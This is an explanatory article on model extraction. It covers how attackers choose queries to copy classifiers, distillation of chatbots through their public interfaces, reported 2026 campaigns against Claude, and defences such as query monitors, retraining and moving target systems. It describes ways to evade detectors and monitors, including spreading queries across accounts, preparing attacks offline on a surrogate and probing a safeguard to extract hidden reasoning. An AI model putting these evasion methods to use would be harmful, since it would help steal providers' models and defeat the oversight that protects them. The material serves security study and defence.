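| The hidden model's answers | 86.4% | 96.2% |

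The result in the first row required no queries. About 1.3 million queries improved on it by only about one percentage point, even though the copy learned from the answers of a model trained on nearly a thousand times as much data.

Shafran and colleagues' main experiments compare sources of queries, not rules for choosing queries from one source, so they don't refute the two-point margin in *ActiveThief*. That margin looks about right given the research they cite on active learning with human labellers, which reports gains of at most 5 to 7% on small photographs when the learner can have 5 or 10% of the data labelled. There is no obvious reason to expect an extraction attack to do much better.

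### Whether the rule still matters

Researchers still describe the choice of queries differently. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) states that the efficiency of training a surrogate "heavily depends" on which queries are chosen. *ALDEN* (2026), which uses active learning to extract private documents from systems that search a database before answering, cites *ActiveThief* and work by Shi and colleagues as evidence that active learning is powerful. By contrast, *CREDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to prove that a model is a stolen copy, includes plain random querying among its test attacks and calls it weaker but still realistic.

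The best recent evidence for choosing queries actively comes from an easy case. In Gaikwad's test on census data, a copy trained with *ActiveThief*'s uncertainty rule disagreed with the hidden model a quarter as often as one trained on random queries, but the hidden model was a logistic regression, and both attackers drew on data from the right distribution. For deep networks, Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank extraction methods across papers because the comparisons change several things at once, including the extra data, the type of surrogate and the precision of the answers. A fair test would vary only the rule for choosing queries and repeat every run several times. Pal and colleagues varied only the rule, but they did not repeat their runs in this way.

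For now, it seems reasonable to expect that a good rule for choosing queries from a given pool will save an attacker up to about a third of them. How closely the copy can match the original model depends mostly on the pool.

### Why the copies stop improving

With small photographs, a copy trained by querying every picture in the pool still disagreed with the hidden model on 15% of test inputs. No selection rule could have closed the gap, because there were no pictures left to choose. Part of the cause is probably that the pool didn't look enough like the test pictures. In the attack by Jagielski and colleagues described earlier, 250 queries from a better-matched collection, along with its unqueried pictures, gave 88.8% agreement on the same kind of task. That agreement is higher than 120,000 queries from ImageNet achieved, but the comparison favors the 250-query attack, in which the attacker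 also saw probabilities and trained a different network.

The attack with invented images gets past this kind of plateau without any real data, but it takes 20 million queries. On a plot that ends at 100,000 queries, the plateau would look permanent.

Further queries can also stop helping because of the surrogate. A linear copy of a decision tree stops improving because no straight boundary fits the tree. A deep network can represent almost any boundary, so the main problem is what it will learn from a limited number of answers. In the ImageNet experiment, a surrogate with 200 layers reached 96.2% and one with 50 layers reached 94.6% from the same queries. Orekondy and colleagues found that architecture made little difference. However, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examines their attack, points out that the attacker builds the copy on large networks that somebody else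 has already trained and published. According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), copying across architectures worked well provided that both the hidden model and the copy were built on such pretrained networks.

Randomness in training also kept Jagielski and colleagues' copies of a clothing classifier, itself about 90% accurate, at about 93% agreement with the original. Even copies trained with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples differed, because graphics processors introduce small random differences in the arithmetic. The disagreements fell mainly on atypical pictures, where the classifier had the least evidence to use. On pictures altered to fool the classifier, agreement was 67% when no source of randomness was fixed and 74% when every source except the processors was fixed. These figures matter more than the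 93% to an attacker who plans to use the copy for evasion.

But 93% is not a general limit, since Jagielski and colleagues' copies reached 97.6% on photographs of house numbers with 4,000 queries. The clothing experiment also kept the labelled pictures fixed and changed only the training, so it shows how much two copies can differ when trained on the same answers. It did not test whether answers about new pictures would have made the copies more alike.

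As with the single threshold, many networks fit all the answers, and each training run produces a different one. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, tried to measure how much these networks differ. They copied three classifiers that use census data to predict a person's income bracket, employment and whether the person has recently moved. From each copy they made thousands of variants by randomly switching off a small share of its units. For income, even with the smallest shares switched off, they could find a variant that disagreed with the copy on 8 to 10% of people.

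They also report a larger figure, the share of people about whom at least one variant disagrees with the copy. For the classifier of recent moves, it was between 40 and 100% at the same low settings, although each variant differed from the copy on at most a negligible share of people. The figure is high mostly because there are so many variants. If each of 5,000 variants independently differed from the copy on one person in a thousand, 99% of people would get a different answer from at least one of them. The 8 to 10% is more useful, but it describes disturbed versions of one copy, which may differ more or less than copies from separate attacks would.

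An attacker stuck on a plateau can learn something about its cause without sending another query. The attacker trains a second surrogate on the same answers with a different random start, then compares the two on pictures from the real task, if any are available. Suppose both copies disagree with the hidden model on 15% of inputs. If they disagree with each other nearly as often, there are too few constraints in the answers so far, and chance in training determines many of the copies' predictions. If they almost always agree with each other, they share a mistake, which suggests a problem with the pool or the type of surrogate. Training a larger network on the same answers can help to tell which. The two copies also form a committee, and the rule of Seung and colleagues is to query next the pictures on which its members disagree.

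## Language models copied through their public interfaces

The classifiers in the earlier cases choose from a short list of labels, whereas a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT answers with text, sometimes pages of it. Anyone can collect those answers and train another model on them, which engineers call distillation. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. An outsider who does this without permission is extracting the model, and the surrogate is often called the student.

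Suppose a competitor wants to copy a chatbot that the bank has added to its website. The competitor asks whether a new customer can raise the limit on a card, and the chatbot answers "Yes, after three months". Language models write one token at a time, so the competitor can check the probability its surrogate gives each token in turn. In this example, every word is one token.

| Token | Probability under the surrogate | Surprise |
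|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| after | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| three | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| months | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The surprise of a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. The full answer gives the competitor seven bits, whereas a bare "yes" would have given one. The competitor then adjusts the surrogate's parameters to raise these four probabilities. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and most extraction attacks on language models use some form of it.

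At half a bit per token, ten thousand answers of 600 tokens carry three million bits, while the same number of accept-or-reject labels carry at most ten thousand. For a model with 70 billion parameters, however, three million bits is only one bit for every 23,000 parameters. Nobody can recover such a model's parameters from its answers, apart from the final layer, which Carlini and colleagues recovered. The attacker instead starts from a surrogate that already writes fluently and can state many of the same facts, and uses the answers to change the surrogate's behavior.

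Many of the bits are also useless to the attacker. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so some of the bits are noise, like the bank's flipped answers. Much of the rest concerns wording, and the competitor would have learned the same rule from "Yes, once three months have passed."

Probes are also harder to choose for a language model. A fraudster looks for payments on which the remaining candidate models disagree, but two language models will word their answers differently on almost any prompt, so disagreement doesn't show which prompts are worth sending. A language model also has many skills instead of a single boundary to find, and a surrogate learns each skill at its own rate. It can match the original in arithmetic while learning nothing about tax law.

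### Four attacks at three query budgets

A copy can give the right answer in the wrong style, or the reverse, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, measured three things separately:

- Capability is the average accuracy on six public tests, which cover general knowledge, common sense, science and school mathematics.
- Fidelity is the resemblance between the surrogate's text and the hidden model's text on 3,000 other prompts. The score, called BERTScore, matches words by their meaning in context. It is 1 for identical texts and about 0 for unrelated ones, so it isn't the share of matching answers used for classifiers.
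- Repetition, their measure of output quality, is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that have already occurred in it.

The hidden model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same family but with about a ninth as many parameters. The attackers saw only the hidden model's text output. They had a pool of 100,000 prompts, four fifths from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from public question sets. Liu and colleagues ran six attacks with 1,000 queries each, and repeated four of them with 100 and 10,000 queries.

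Of those four, SeqKD is the simplest. It trains the surrogate directly on the hidden model's answers to prompts from the pool. SODA further trains SeqKD's surrogate to prefer the hidden model's answers to its own. Model Leeching puts prompts from the pool into templates and keeps only the answer, without the surrounding text. QEDKS is the closest to query synthesis because it starts from three seed questions and builds the rest from templates and follow-up questions about earlier answers.

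| Attack | Queries | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 100 | 60.7% | 0.343 | 12.1% |
| | 1,000 | 61.1% | 0.337 | 12.4% |
| | 10,000 | 60.5% | 0.139 | 46.4% |
| SODA | 100 | 60.9% | 0.344 | 12.2% |
| | 1,000 | 61.1% | 0.338 | 12.2% |
| | 10,000 | 61.4% | 0.159 | 40.6% |
| Model Leeching | 100 | 61.7% | 0.337 | 12.2% |
| | 1,000 | 61.1% | 0.073 | 5.5% |
| | 10,000 | 56.3% | −0.009 | 4.8% |
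| QEDKS | 100 | 59.9% | 0.350 | 12.3% |
| | 1,000 | 59.1% | 0.349 | 11.9% |
| | 10,000 | 57.7% | 0.350 | 12.3% |

With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's surrogate is about as accurate as before, but its text is less like the hidden model's, and nearly half of its four-token sequences are repeats. Its accuracy can hold up because in five of the six accuracy tests the surrogate writes nothing. Liu and colleagues only check which of the given options it assigns the highest probability, so a model that repeats itself when writing can still do well. Model Leeching loses accuracy and fidelity but repeats itself less, presumably because short answers leave little room for repetition. QEDKS keeps its fidelity and loses two points of accuracy.

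An attack can also do well on one skill and poorly on another. GAD, another attack, trains a second model to distinguish the surrogate's answers from the hidden model's, and rewards the surrogate when the second model confuses the two. With 1,000 queries, GAD had the best score of the six attacks on school mathematics (86.1%) and the worst on the general-knowledge test MMLU (35.1%, compared with 58.6% for SeqKD).

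None of these curves has the usual steep rise followed by a plateau, most likely because the surrogate was already near its plateau before the attack. After 100 queries, all four attacks have almost the same fidelity and repetition, although Model Leeching trains on very different text from the others. By then, SeqKD's surrogate had received only three or four parameter updates, going by the published settings and assuming it was trained on one processor. The figures at 100 queries are therefore probably close to those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before the attack. Liu and colleagues don't report that model's scores, so their results don't show how much any of the four attacks improved on it.

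Liu and colleagues do include an untrained surrogate in their tests of defences. In those tests, the hidden model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They measured fidelity, in the sense used for classifiers, by counting how often various models chose the same option as the hidden model on 508 multiple-choice questions.

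| Model | Agreement with the hidden model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before any attack | 27.8% |
| After SeqKD, 1,000 queries | 25.2% |
| After SODA, 1,000 queries | 25.4% |
| After QEDKS, 1,000 queries | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no attack | 70.5% |

SeqKD and SODA gained nothing on this measure. QEDKS gained 19 points, but an attacker who downloaded the instruction-trained version of the same small model would have had 70.5% agreement without sending a query. As with the image classifiers, what the attacker started with mattered more than the queries.

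Liu and colleagues ran this comparison to see whether agreement can expose a stolen copy. It can't, at least with these questions, because an owner who relied on it would suspect Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first, and would suspect an unrelated Mistral model (36.0%) before the copies made by SeqKD and SODA.

Which attack is more accurate also depends on the models. With the Llama pair, SeqKD was two points more accurate than QEDKS at 1,000 queries. With the Qwen pair and undefended answers, QEDKS was almost six points more accurate.

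### Why more answers can make a copy worse

In this benchmark, the smaller sets of pool prompts are subsets of the larger ones. An attacker who has 10,000 answers from SeqKD could train on only the first 1,000, so the extra answers can't have taken any information away, and the damage to the surrogate comes from the training. A careful attacker would hold back some answers, test the surrogate on them during training, and keep the best version. Liu and colleagues always kept the final version and did not retune the training settings for each budget. This makes the comparison between attacks fairer, but the curves probably understate what an attacker could do with 10,000 answers.

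Their explanation is that the effect of a larger budget depends on what the surrogate trains on. This is convincing for Model Leeching's fidelity, because a surrogate trained only on stripped answers learns to write them, and does so more consistently with more examples. It accounts less completely for Model Leeching's five-point loss of accuracy. At 10,000 queries, the settings imply about 1,250 parameter updates at ten times SeqKD's learning rate, which may have overwritten some of what the surrogate had already learned. But QEDKS used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data, and lost only two points.

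Nobody has explained the loops in SeqKD's text. Long training alone doesn't seem to cause them, since QEDKS trained for longer on complete answers and its text stayed the same. SODA's surrogate starts as SeqKD's and presumably inherits its loops, so they add little evidence. The hidden model's own answers to the later prompts could be checked for loops and for cut-offs at the 1,536-token limit, since the surrogate would learn to imitate both.

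Small changes in the table may be noise, because each figure comes from one training run. Elsewhere in the same study, SeqKD with 1,000 queries and apparently the same two models reached an accuracy of 58.3% and a fidelity of 0.374, compared with 61.1% and 0.337 in the table. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A two-point change between budgets is therefore weak evidence, but the collapse in fidelity for three of the four attacks is far too large to dismiss as noise.

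### Campaigns of millions of exchanges

The campaigns that AI companies have reported range from about ten to about fifteen thousand times the benchmark's largest budget. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting the capabilities of its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed to them over 16 million exchanges sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and other technical traces.

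Anthropic later reported larger figures. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), raised the total for Alibaba again and accused seven China-based laboratories in all.

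| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals can't be added.

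The February campaigns targeted coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision and reasoning. In some exchanges, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to guide another model's training. Laboratories can also use Claude to write practice tasks. The surrogate does not simply imitate Claude's answer in either case, so exchanges, like queries to a classifier, are not a fixed unit.

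Anthropic claims that customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek wrote some of the queries, and that the two laboratories forwarded them to Claude and kept at least some of the answers as training data. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Such queries are not selected for their information gain, but they come from the kind of traffic that the surrogate will have to handle. The attackers who used pools of unrelated photographs lacked queries of this kind.

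In another case from the same report, a laboratory that Anthropic doesn't name sent over twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its step-by-step reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. This adaptive probing resembles the explore and exploit phases of Sethi and Kantardzic's attacks, except that the attacker was probing a safeguard to get more informative answers. The reasoning behind the answer to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, even when the answer is a single number.

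### Replies, and claims by others

None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce did reply to the US government's allegations. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard. (Anthropic is itself defending lawsuits from music publishers who say that it trained Claude on song lyrics without a licence.)

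Other American developers have made similar accusations. On 12 February OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts (Khilar, 2026, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*). In late September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A month later, International Business Times UK covered allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation*, 2026).

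The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest claim in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and puts the amount extracted since late 2024 at billions of tokens. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They list the models and skills targeted but give no measured gains. Some of the dates also conflict. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the agencies' own account R1 came out early that year.

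### No learning curve in the totals

These totals don't show where further queries stopped helping. The campaigns covered many skills, and the resulting gains are not public. Drawing a learning curve for even one skill would require testing the surrogate on it after several different numbers of exchanges. The laboratories may have done this, but they haven't published the results. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. By Anthropic's February count, MiniMax sent almost ninety times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but outsiders can't tell which of the two learned more.

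The closest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's remark in the September report that, in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Anthropic gives no figures, and the remark would be true whether the gains had levelled off long before 151 million exchanges or were still growing at that point. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that distillation works, since it has asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible.

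Anthropic's counts imply that Alibaba's campaign grew from an average of 640,000 exchanges a day in the period up to early June to 1.6 million a day from May to July, though Anthropic may have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba between the two counts. Such growth could occur even after returns had flattened. The proxy services that sell this access often use stolen cards and credentials, according to Anthropic. If that makes exchanges cheap, a laboratory has reason to continue far past the point where returns flatten, just as the fraudster should send more probes when each one costs less.

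The hidden model also keeps changing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Each release starts a new learning curve, so a laboratory that switches this fast may never reach the point where further queries to the old model stop helping. The surrogates change too. Alibaba allegedly used Claude's answers in three successive versions of its Qwen models.

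Copying a model through distillation presumably has a limit. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It states that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller systems but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. This is plausible for small surrogates, but the review doesn't measure how closely they match the leading model.

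A provider can try to limit how good a copy can get, however many queries are made. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data. Liu and colleagues tested three defenses of this kind with 1,000 queries. The largest effect was on QEDKS, where one defense cut the surrogate's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% and its fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. The same defense lowered SeqKD's accuracy by less than a point and raised SODA's by about half a point. Given how much SeqKD's results varied within the study, most of these changes in accuracy are too small to interpret.

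Providers can also monitor queries, which may limit what an attacker learns even if it catches nobody. In Khilar's tests with a small surrogate, campaigns that no detector caught transferred at least 58% less gain than a detectable campaign.

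## Detectors that watch for probing and are retrained

People who profit from malware need a new version whenever a detector starts to block the old one. Network intruders have the same problem with intrusion detectors, which classify connections instead of programs. Because both run long campaigns, knowing how a detector classifies inputs is more useful to them than to a spammer with one message to send. But a long campaign also gives the detector's owner time to check incoming queries for signs of probing and to replace the model before an attacker has finished learning it.

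A typical malware detector records, as ones and zeros, whether a program uses a certain library, asks for a certain permission or contacts a certain network address. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, point out that an attacker can't change such features gradually, because a program either calls a function or doesn't. The attacker therefore has no midpoints to probe, like Lowd and Meek's spammer, who could only add or remove whole words, and must also keep the altered program working.

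### Probing before and after the knee

Suppose that 5% of an attacker's new versions get past the detector by luck. After 1,500 probes, the point in Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments beyond which more probes helped little, the attacker has a surrogate that raises this to 85%. The surrogate cuts the average number of submissions per accepted version from 20 to about 1.2, because the attacker can use it to discard most of the failures on their own computer, where testing uses no submissions and nobody else sees it. Even counting the 1,500 probes, the attacker makes fewer submissions in total once the campaign needs at least 80 accepted versions.

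A query limit doesn't change this much. If the owner allows 100 submissions a day, the guesser gets five versions through each day. The learner gets nothing useful for 15 days, then gets 85 versions through each day, and is ahead by the end of day 16. The limit slows both attackers, but it removes the learner's advantage only if it keeps the learner from reaching the knee, which would happen if the owner also replaced the detector every week with an unrelated one.

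Even then, the limit has to take effect well before the knee, because learning curves rise gradually. On the two datasets where evasion was still improving between 1,000 and 1,500 probes, it had already reached 71% and 80% at 1,000. Limits also usually apply per account, so a learner with ten accounts needs a day and a half instead of 15 days.

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study*, criticise earlier research for assuming that an attacker always knows the classifier's current boundary, even though the owner keeps updating it. They argue that in practice the attacker would have to relearn the boundary after each update and finish before the next one. This takes intensive probing, and the number of probes grows with the number of features. Documents and images can have tens or hundreds of thousands of features.

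### The price of a rejected probe

So far every query has cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for security systems. Someone who uploads an ordinary holiday photo to a social network attracts no attention, even after hundreds of photos. Someone whose upload the filter classifies as pornographic may lose the account. They call such a query flagged, and write the cost of an attack as

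cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of all queries and Q_flagged the number of flagged ones. Every query costs c₀, and a flagged query costs an additional c_flagged, which is usually much larger. A query counts as flagged if the filter flags it, even wrongly, so a puppy photo that the filter mistakes for pornography counts, while a disguised pornographic image that gets past it doesn't.

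They tested existing attacks under this rule on a photograph classifier, treating the class the attacker wanted to escape as the forbidden one. Depending on the attack, 50% to 84% of queries were flagged. One attack needed 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. If each query costs a tenth of a cent and each flagged query also costs a dollar for a new account, the attacker pays $1.75 for the queries and $953 for the accounts.

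The theory of the single threshold would predict a share of about half, because a filter is equally likely to accept or reject the most informative probe.

In the malware campaign, heavily penalizing rejected queries makes every attack harder, but it also gives a patient attacker a stronger reason to build a surrogate. The guesser collects 19 rejections for every accepted version. If half of the learner's 1,500 probes fail, it collects about 750 rejections while building the surrogate, and then fewer than one for every five accepted versions. If only rejections count against the attacker, learning becomes the better strategy after 40 accepted versions instead of 80.

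Attackers can also adapt by making fewer queries that get flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of these attacks needed a few times as many unflagged queries, while others needed hundreds of times as many. They recommend that researchers report both counts, so that anyone can work out what an attack on a particular system would require. The argument also assumes that the owner sees the flagged queries and can link them to an account. An attacker who tests programs against a copy of the detector on a private computer may avoid being seen or identified.

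### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A service can notice probing even when its detector accepts the probes. Miller and colleagues note that inputs with random values look unlike anything a legitimate customer would send. They expect a service to recognise even ten such queries from one account as abnormal, but they didn't test this. Probes that search for the boundary can look natural individually, but a service can spot them because they resemble each other.

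The queries resemble one another because of how such searches work. When an attacker repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1, the first two probes are 0.25 apart, the next gap is 0.125, and the ninth and tenth probes are less than 0.001 apart. An attacker who wants to alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it has a similar problem in thousands of dimensions. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives two reasons why the queries bunch together. Each step of the search changes the current picture only a little, and because a label carries so little information, the attacker has to query many pictures around the current one to find out which way the boundary runs.

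Their defence checks every incoming picture against the account's history.

1. A neural network converts the picture into 256 numbers. They trained it to give nearly the same numbers to a picture and to a slightly rotated or brightened version of it.
2. The monitor finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account whose numbers are closest, and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a set threshold, the monitor reports an attack. The owner closes the account, and the monitor clears its history.

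They set the threshold so that the monitor would raise a false alarm on 0.1% of the training pictures if a customer sent them in random order. They measured the defence by the number of alarms it raised before an attack succeeded, because the attacker has to open a new account after every alarm.

| Attack | Queries per success | Alarms per success | Queries per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the boundary | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
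| Estimates the slope | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |

The last column, calculated by dividing the other two, shows that the monitor raised an alarm almost as soon as it could, every time, against both attacks. The monitor needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so the first possible alarm is at query 51. The second attack set off more alarms only because it sent more queries. An attack that needed 50 queries or fewer would never set off the alarm.

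Chen and colleagues then tried attacks adapted to the defence. The most effective one succeeded in 76% of trials and set off 97 alarms per success, or one for every 138 queries. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries, they estimated that an attacker avoiding every alarm on a single account would pay about $1,500 for one altered picture, compared with about $20 without the defence. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, avoiding every alarm would take more than a year.

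An attacker who has many accounts and doesn't mind losing them is harder to stop this way. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with those from all accounts, and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. It compares short fingerprints of the pictures, because comparing whole pictures would be far too slow. In the paper's test, checking one whole photograph against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes.

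A small colour photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. Blacklight rounds them, which removes very small changes, then slides a window of 20 numbers along the list one position at a time, giving 3,053 overlapping pieces. A hash function converts each piece into a number that looks random and is practically impossible to reverse. The function also uses a secret value, so an attacker can't calculate the results. Blacklight sorts the 3,053 results and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

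If an attacker changes one of the 3,072 numbers, at most 20 of the 3,053 pieces change. On average, fewer than one of the fingerprint's 50 entries changes as a result (50 × 20/3,053 ≈ 0.33), so the fingerprints before and after are nearly always almost identical. Fingerprints of unrelated photographs share almost no entries. Blacklight rejects a query when its fingerprint's overlap with any stored fingerprint exceeds a threshold.

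Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classification tasks. It detected four of the attacks after two to six queries on average, and flagged over 90% of the queries in each. The fifth attack, which follows the decision boundary, took up to about 40 queries to detect, and on two of the tasks Blacklight flagged only 62% and 64% of its queries. No attack succeeded when the service rejected every flagged query.

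In the same test, the monitor of Chen and colleagues flagged fewer than 2% of the queries, and attackers who carried on after an alarm succeeded 78 to 100% of the time. The monitor clears its history after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51 (1.96%), and the low figure does not by itself show poor detection. Which defence looks better depends largely on how expensive accounts are. Chen and colleagues relied on the cost of replacing them, whereas Li and colleagues assumed they were cheap.

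Later work weakened defences of this kind by adapting attacks to them.

The accuracy of these monitors also depends on what honest customers send. Both teams tested them only on pictures, where legitimate queries rarely resemble each other. But a software company that submits each new build of a program to a malware detector sends nearly identical files for months, and a subscription produces the same card payment every month. A threshold that works for photographs could block such customers constantly. Even with varied pictures, a service that receives a million a day would have a thousand false alarms a day at the 0.1% false-alarm rate.

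The defence also doesn't help much against an attacker who will accept any mistake the model makes. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who sent it unrelated pictures would find an error after about 13 pictures on average. The defence is similarly weak against attackers who only want varied inputs accepted. In Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments, a simple blacklist of near-copies failed to stop most of them.

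A monitor's most important gap, for a campaign, is that it can't detect attacks prepared on a surrogate. After the knee, the attacker searches offline and submits the finished attack as a single query, so the monitor has nothing to compare it with. Chen and colleagues therefore combine their monitor with a classifier trained on pictures altered to fool other models. This training reduced the success rate of one attack, using pictures prepared on a separate surrogate, from 73.8% to 14.4%. That is about the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures, so the attacker gained almost nothing from the alterations. But the training also raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%, which makes a wrong answer more likely on every query from an honest user.

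### Which old answers survive a retraining

An owner who can't stop an attacker from reaching the point where further queries add little can still retrain the model, which can make some of what the attacker has learned useless. How much depends on how far retraining changes the model, and in which direction.

Suppose a detector computes a suspicion score between 0 and 1 from one feature that the attacker controls, and blocks any program that scores above a limit of 0.60. The attacker searches for the limit by halving the interval that contains it with each probe, and after ten probes the interval is less than 0.001 wide. The owner then retrains the detector, and the limit moves to 0.65.

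| Old probe | Old answer | Answer now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | accept | accept |
| 0.7500 | reject | reject |
| 0.6250 | reject | accept |
| 0.5625 | accept | accept |
| 0.5938 | accept | accept |
| 0.6094 | reject | accept |
| 0.6016 | reject | accept |
| 0.5977 | accept | accept |
| 0.5996 | accept | accept |
| 0.6006 | reject | accept |

Six of the ten answers are still correct. Only answers to probes between the old limit and the new one can change, and four probes lie there because the search had concentrated on that region. The answers that most helped the attacker locate the old limit are the most likely to be out of date.

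In this case the attacker loses nothing, because the detector still accepts every program it accepted before. The surrogate now rejects some programs that the detector would accept, but the attacker may not notice. If the limit had moved down to 0.55, the surrogate's rejections would still be correct, but its acceptances between 0.55 and 0.60 would be wrong. Programs that the attacker had tuned to score just below 0.60 would all fail at once. Retraining after an attack usually tightens the rule in this way.

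To find the new limit to within 0.001, the attacker can use whatever is known about how far the limit moved. The last column shows how many random probes over the same range would give an expected interval of that width.

| What the attacker knows | Range to search | Halving probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 10 | 1,998 |
| The limit moved by at most 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 8 | 398 |
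| The limit moved by at most 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 7 | 198 |
| The limit rose by at most 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.65 | 6 | 98 |

A halving search is so fast that knowledge from before the retraining saves it only a few probes. For someone who probes at random, that knowledge saves 90% or more of the probes in the last two rows. Retraining that moves a boundary slightly is therefore a weak defence against both attackers, because the first can quickly search again from scratch and the second can skip most of the search.

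An attacker who doesn't know how far the limit moved could also step away from 0.60 in doubling steps (0.601, 0.602, 0.604 and so on) until the answer changes, then repeatedly halve the last gap. For a move of 0.05 this takes 12 probes, more than starting from scratch. It saves probes only for moves smaller than about 0.016.

With many features, the saving applies to each parameter. If the attacker knows that every parameter of a linear detector is still within a tenth of its original range, halving saves a little over three probes per parameter, or about 190 for 57 features.

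### Models that keep changing

In computer security, a moving target defence changes a system on purpose so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) apply the idea to image classifiers in *Morphence-2.0*. They argue that an attack that has worked once on a fixed model will work every time.

One system starts with an accurate network and makes ten variants of it. It adds random noise to each copy's parameters and retrains the copy on its own set of shifted or rotated training pictures. It then trains some of the variants on attack pictures, which makes them harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. The system checks whether each query looks unlike the training data. It sends unusual queries to the hardened variants and ordinary ones to the rest, then returns the answer with the highest confidence from the chosen group. In the experiments,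 the system replaced all ten variants with new ones after 1,000 queries.

A busy service couldn't keep up that pace for long. Suppose a new set takes an hour to train and the service receives ten queries a second, so it answers 36,000 queries while it trains one replacement. With five sets in reserve, Amich and colleagues' rule allows a change every 7,200 queries at first, but the interval grows to 36,000 as the reserve shrinks. An attacker who sends a twentieth of the traffic would then get 1,800 answers from each set, more than the 1,500 that the campaign above needed.

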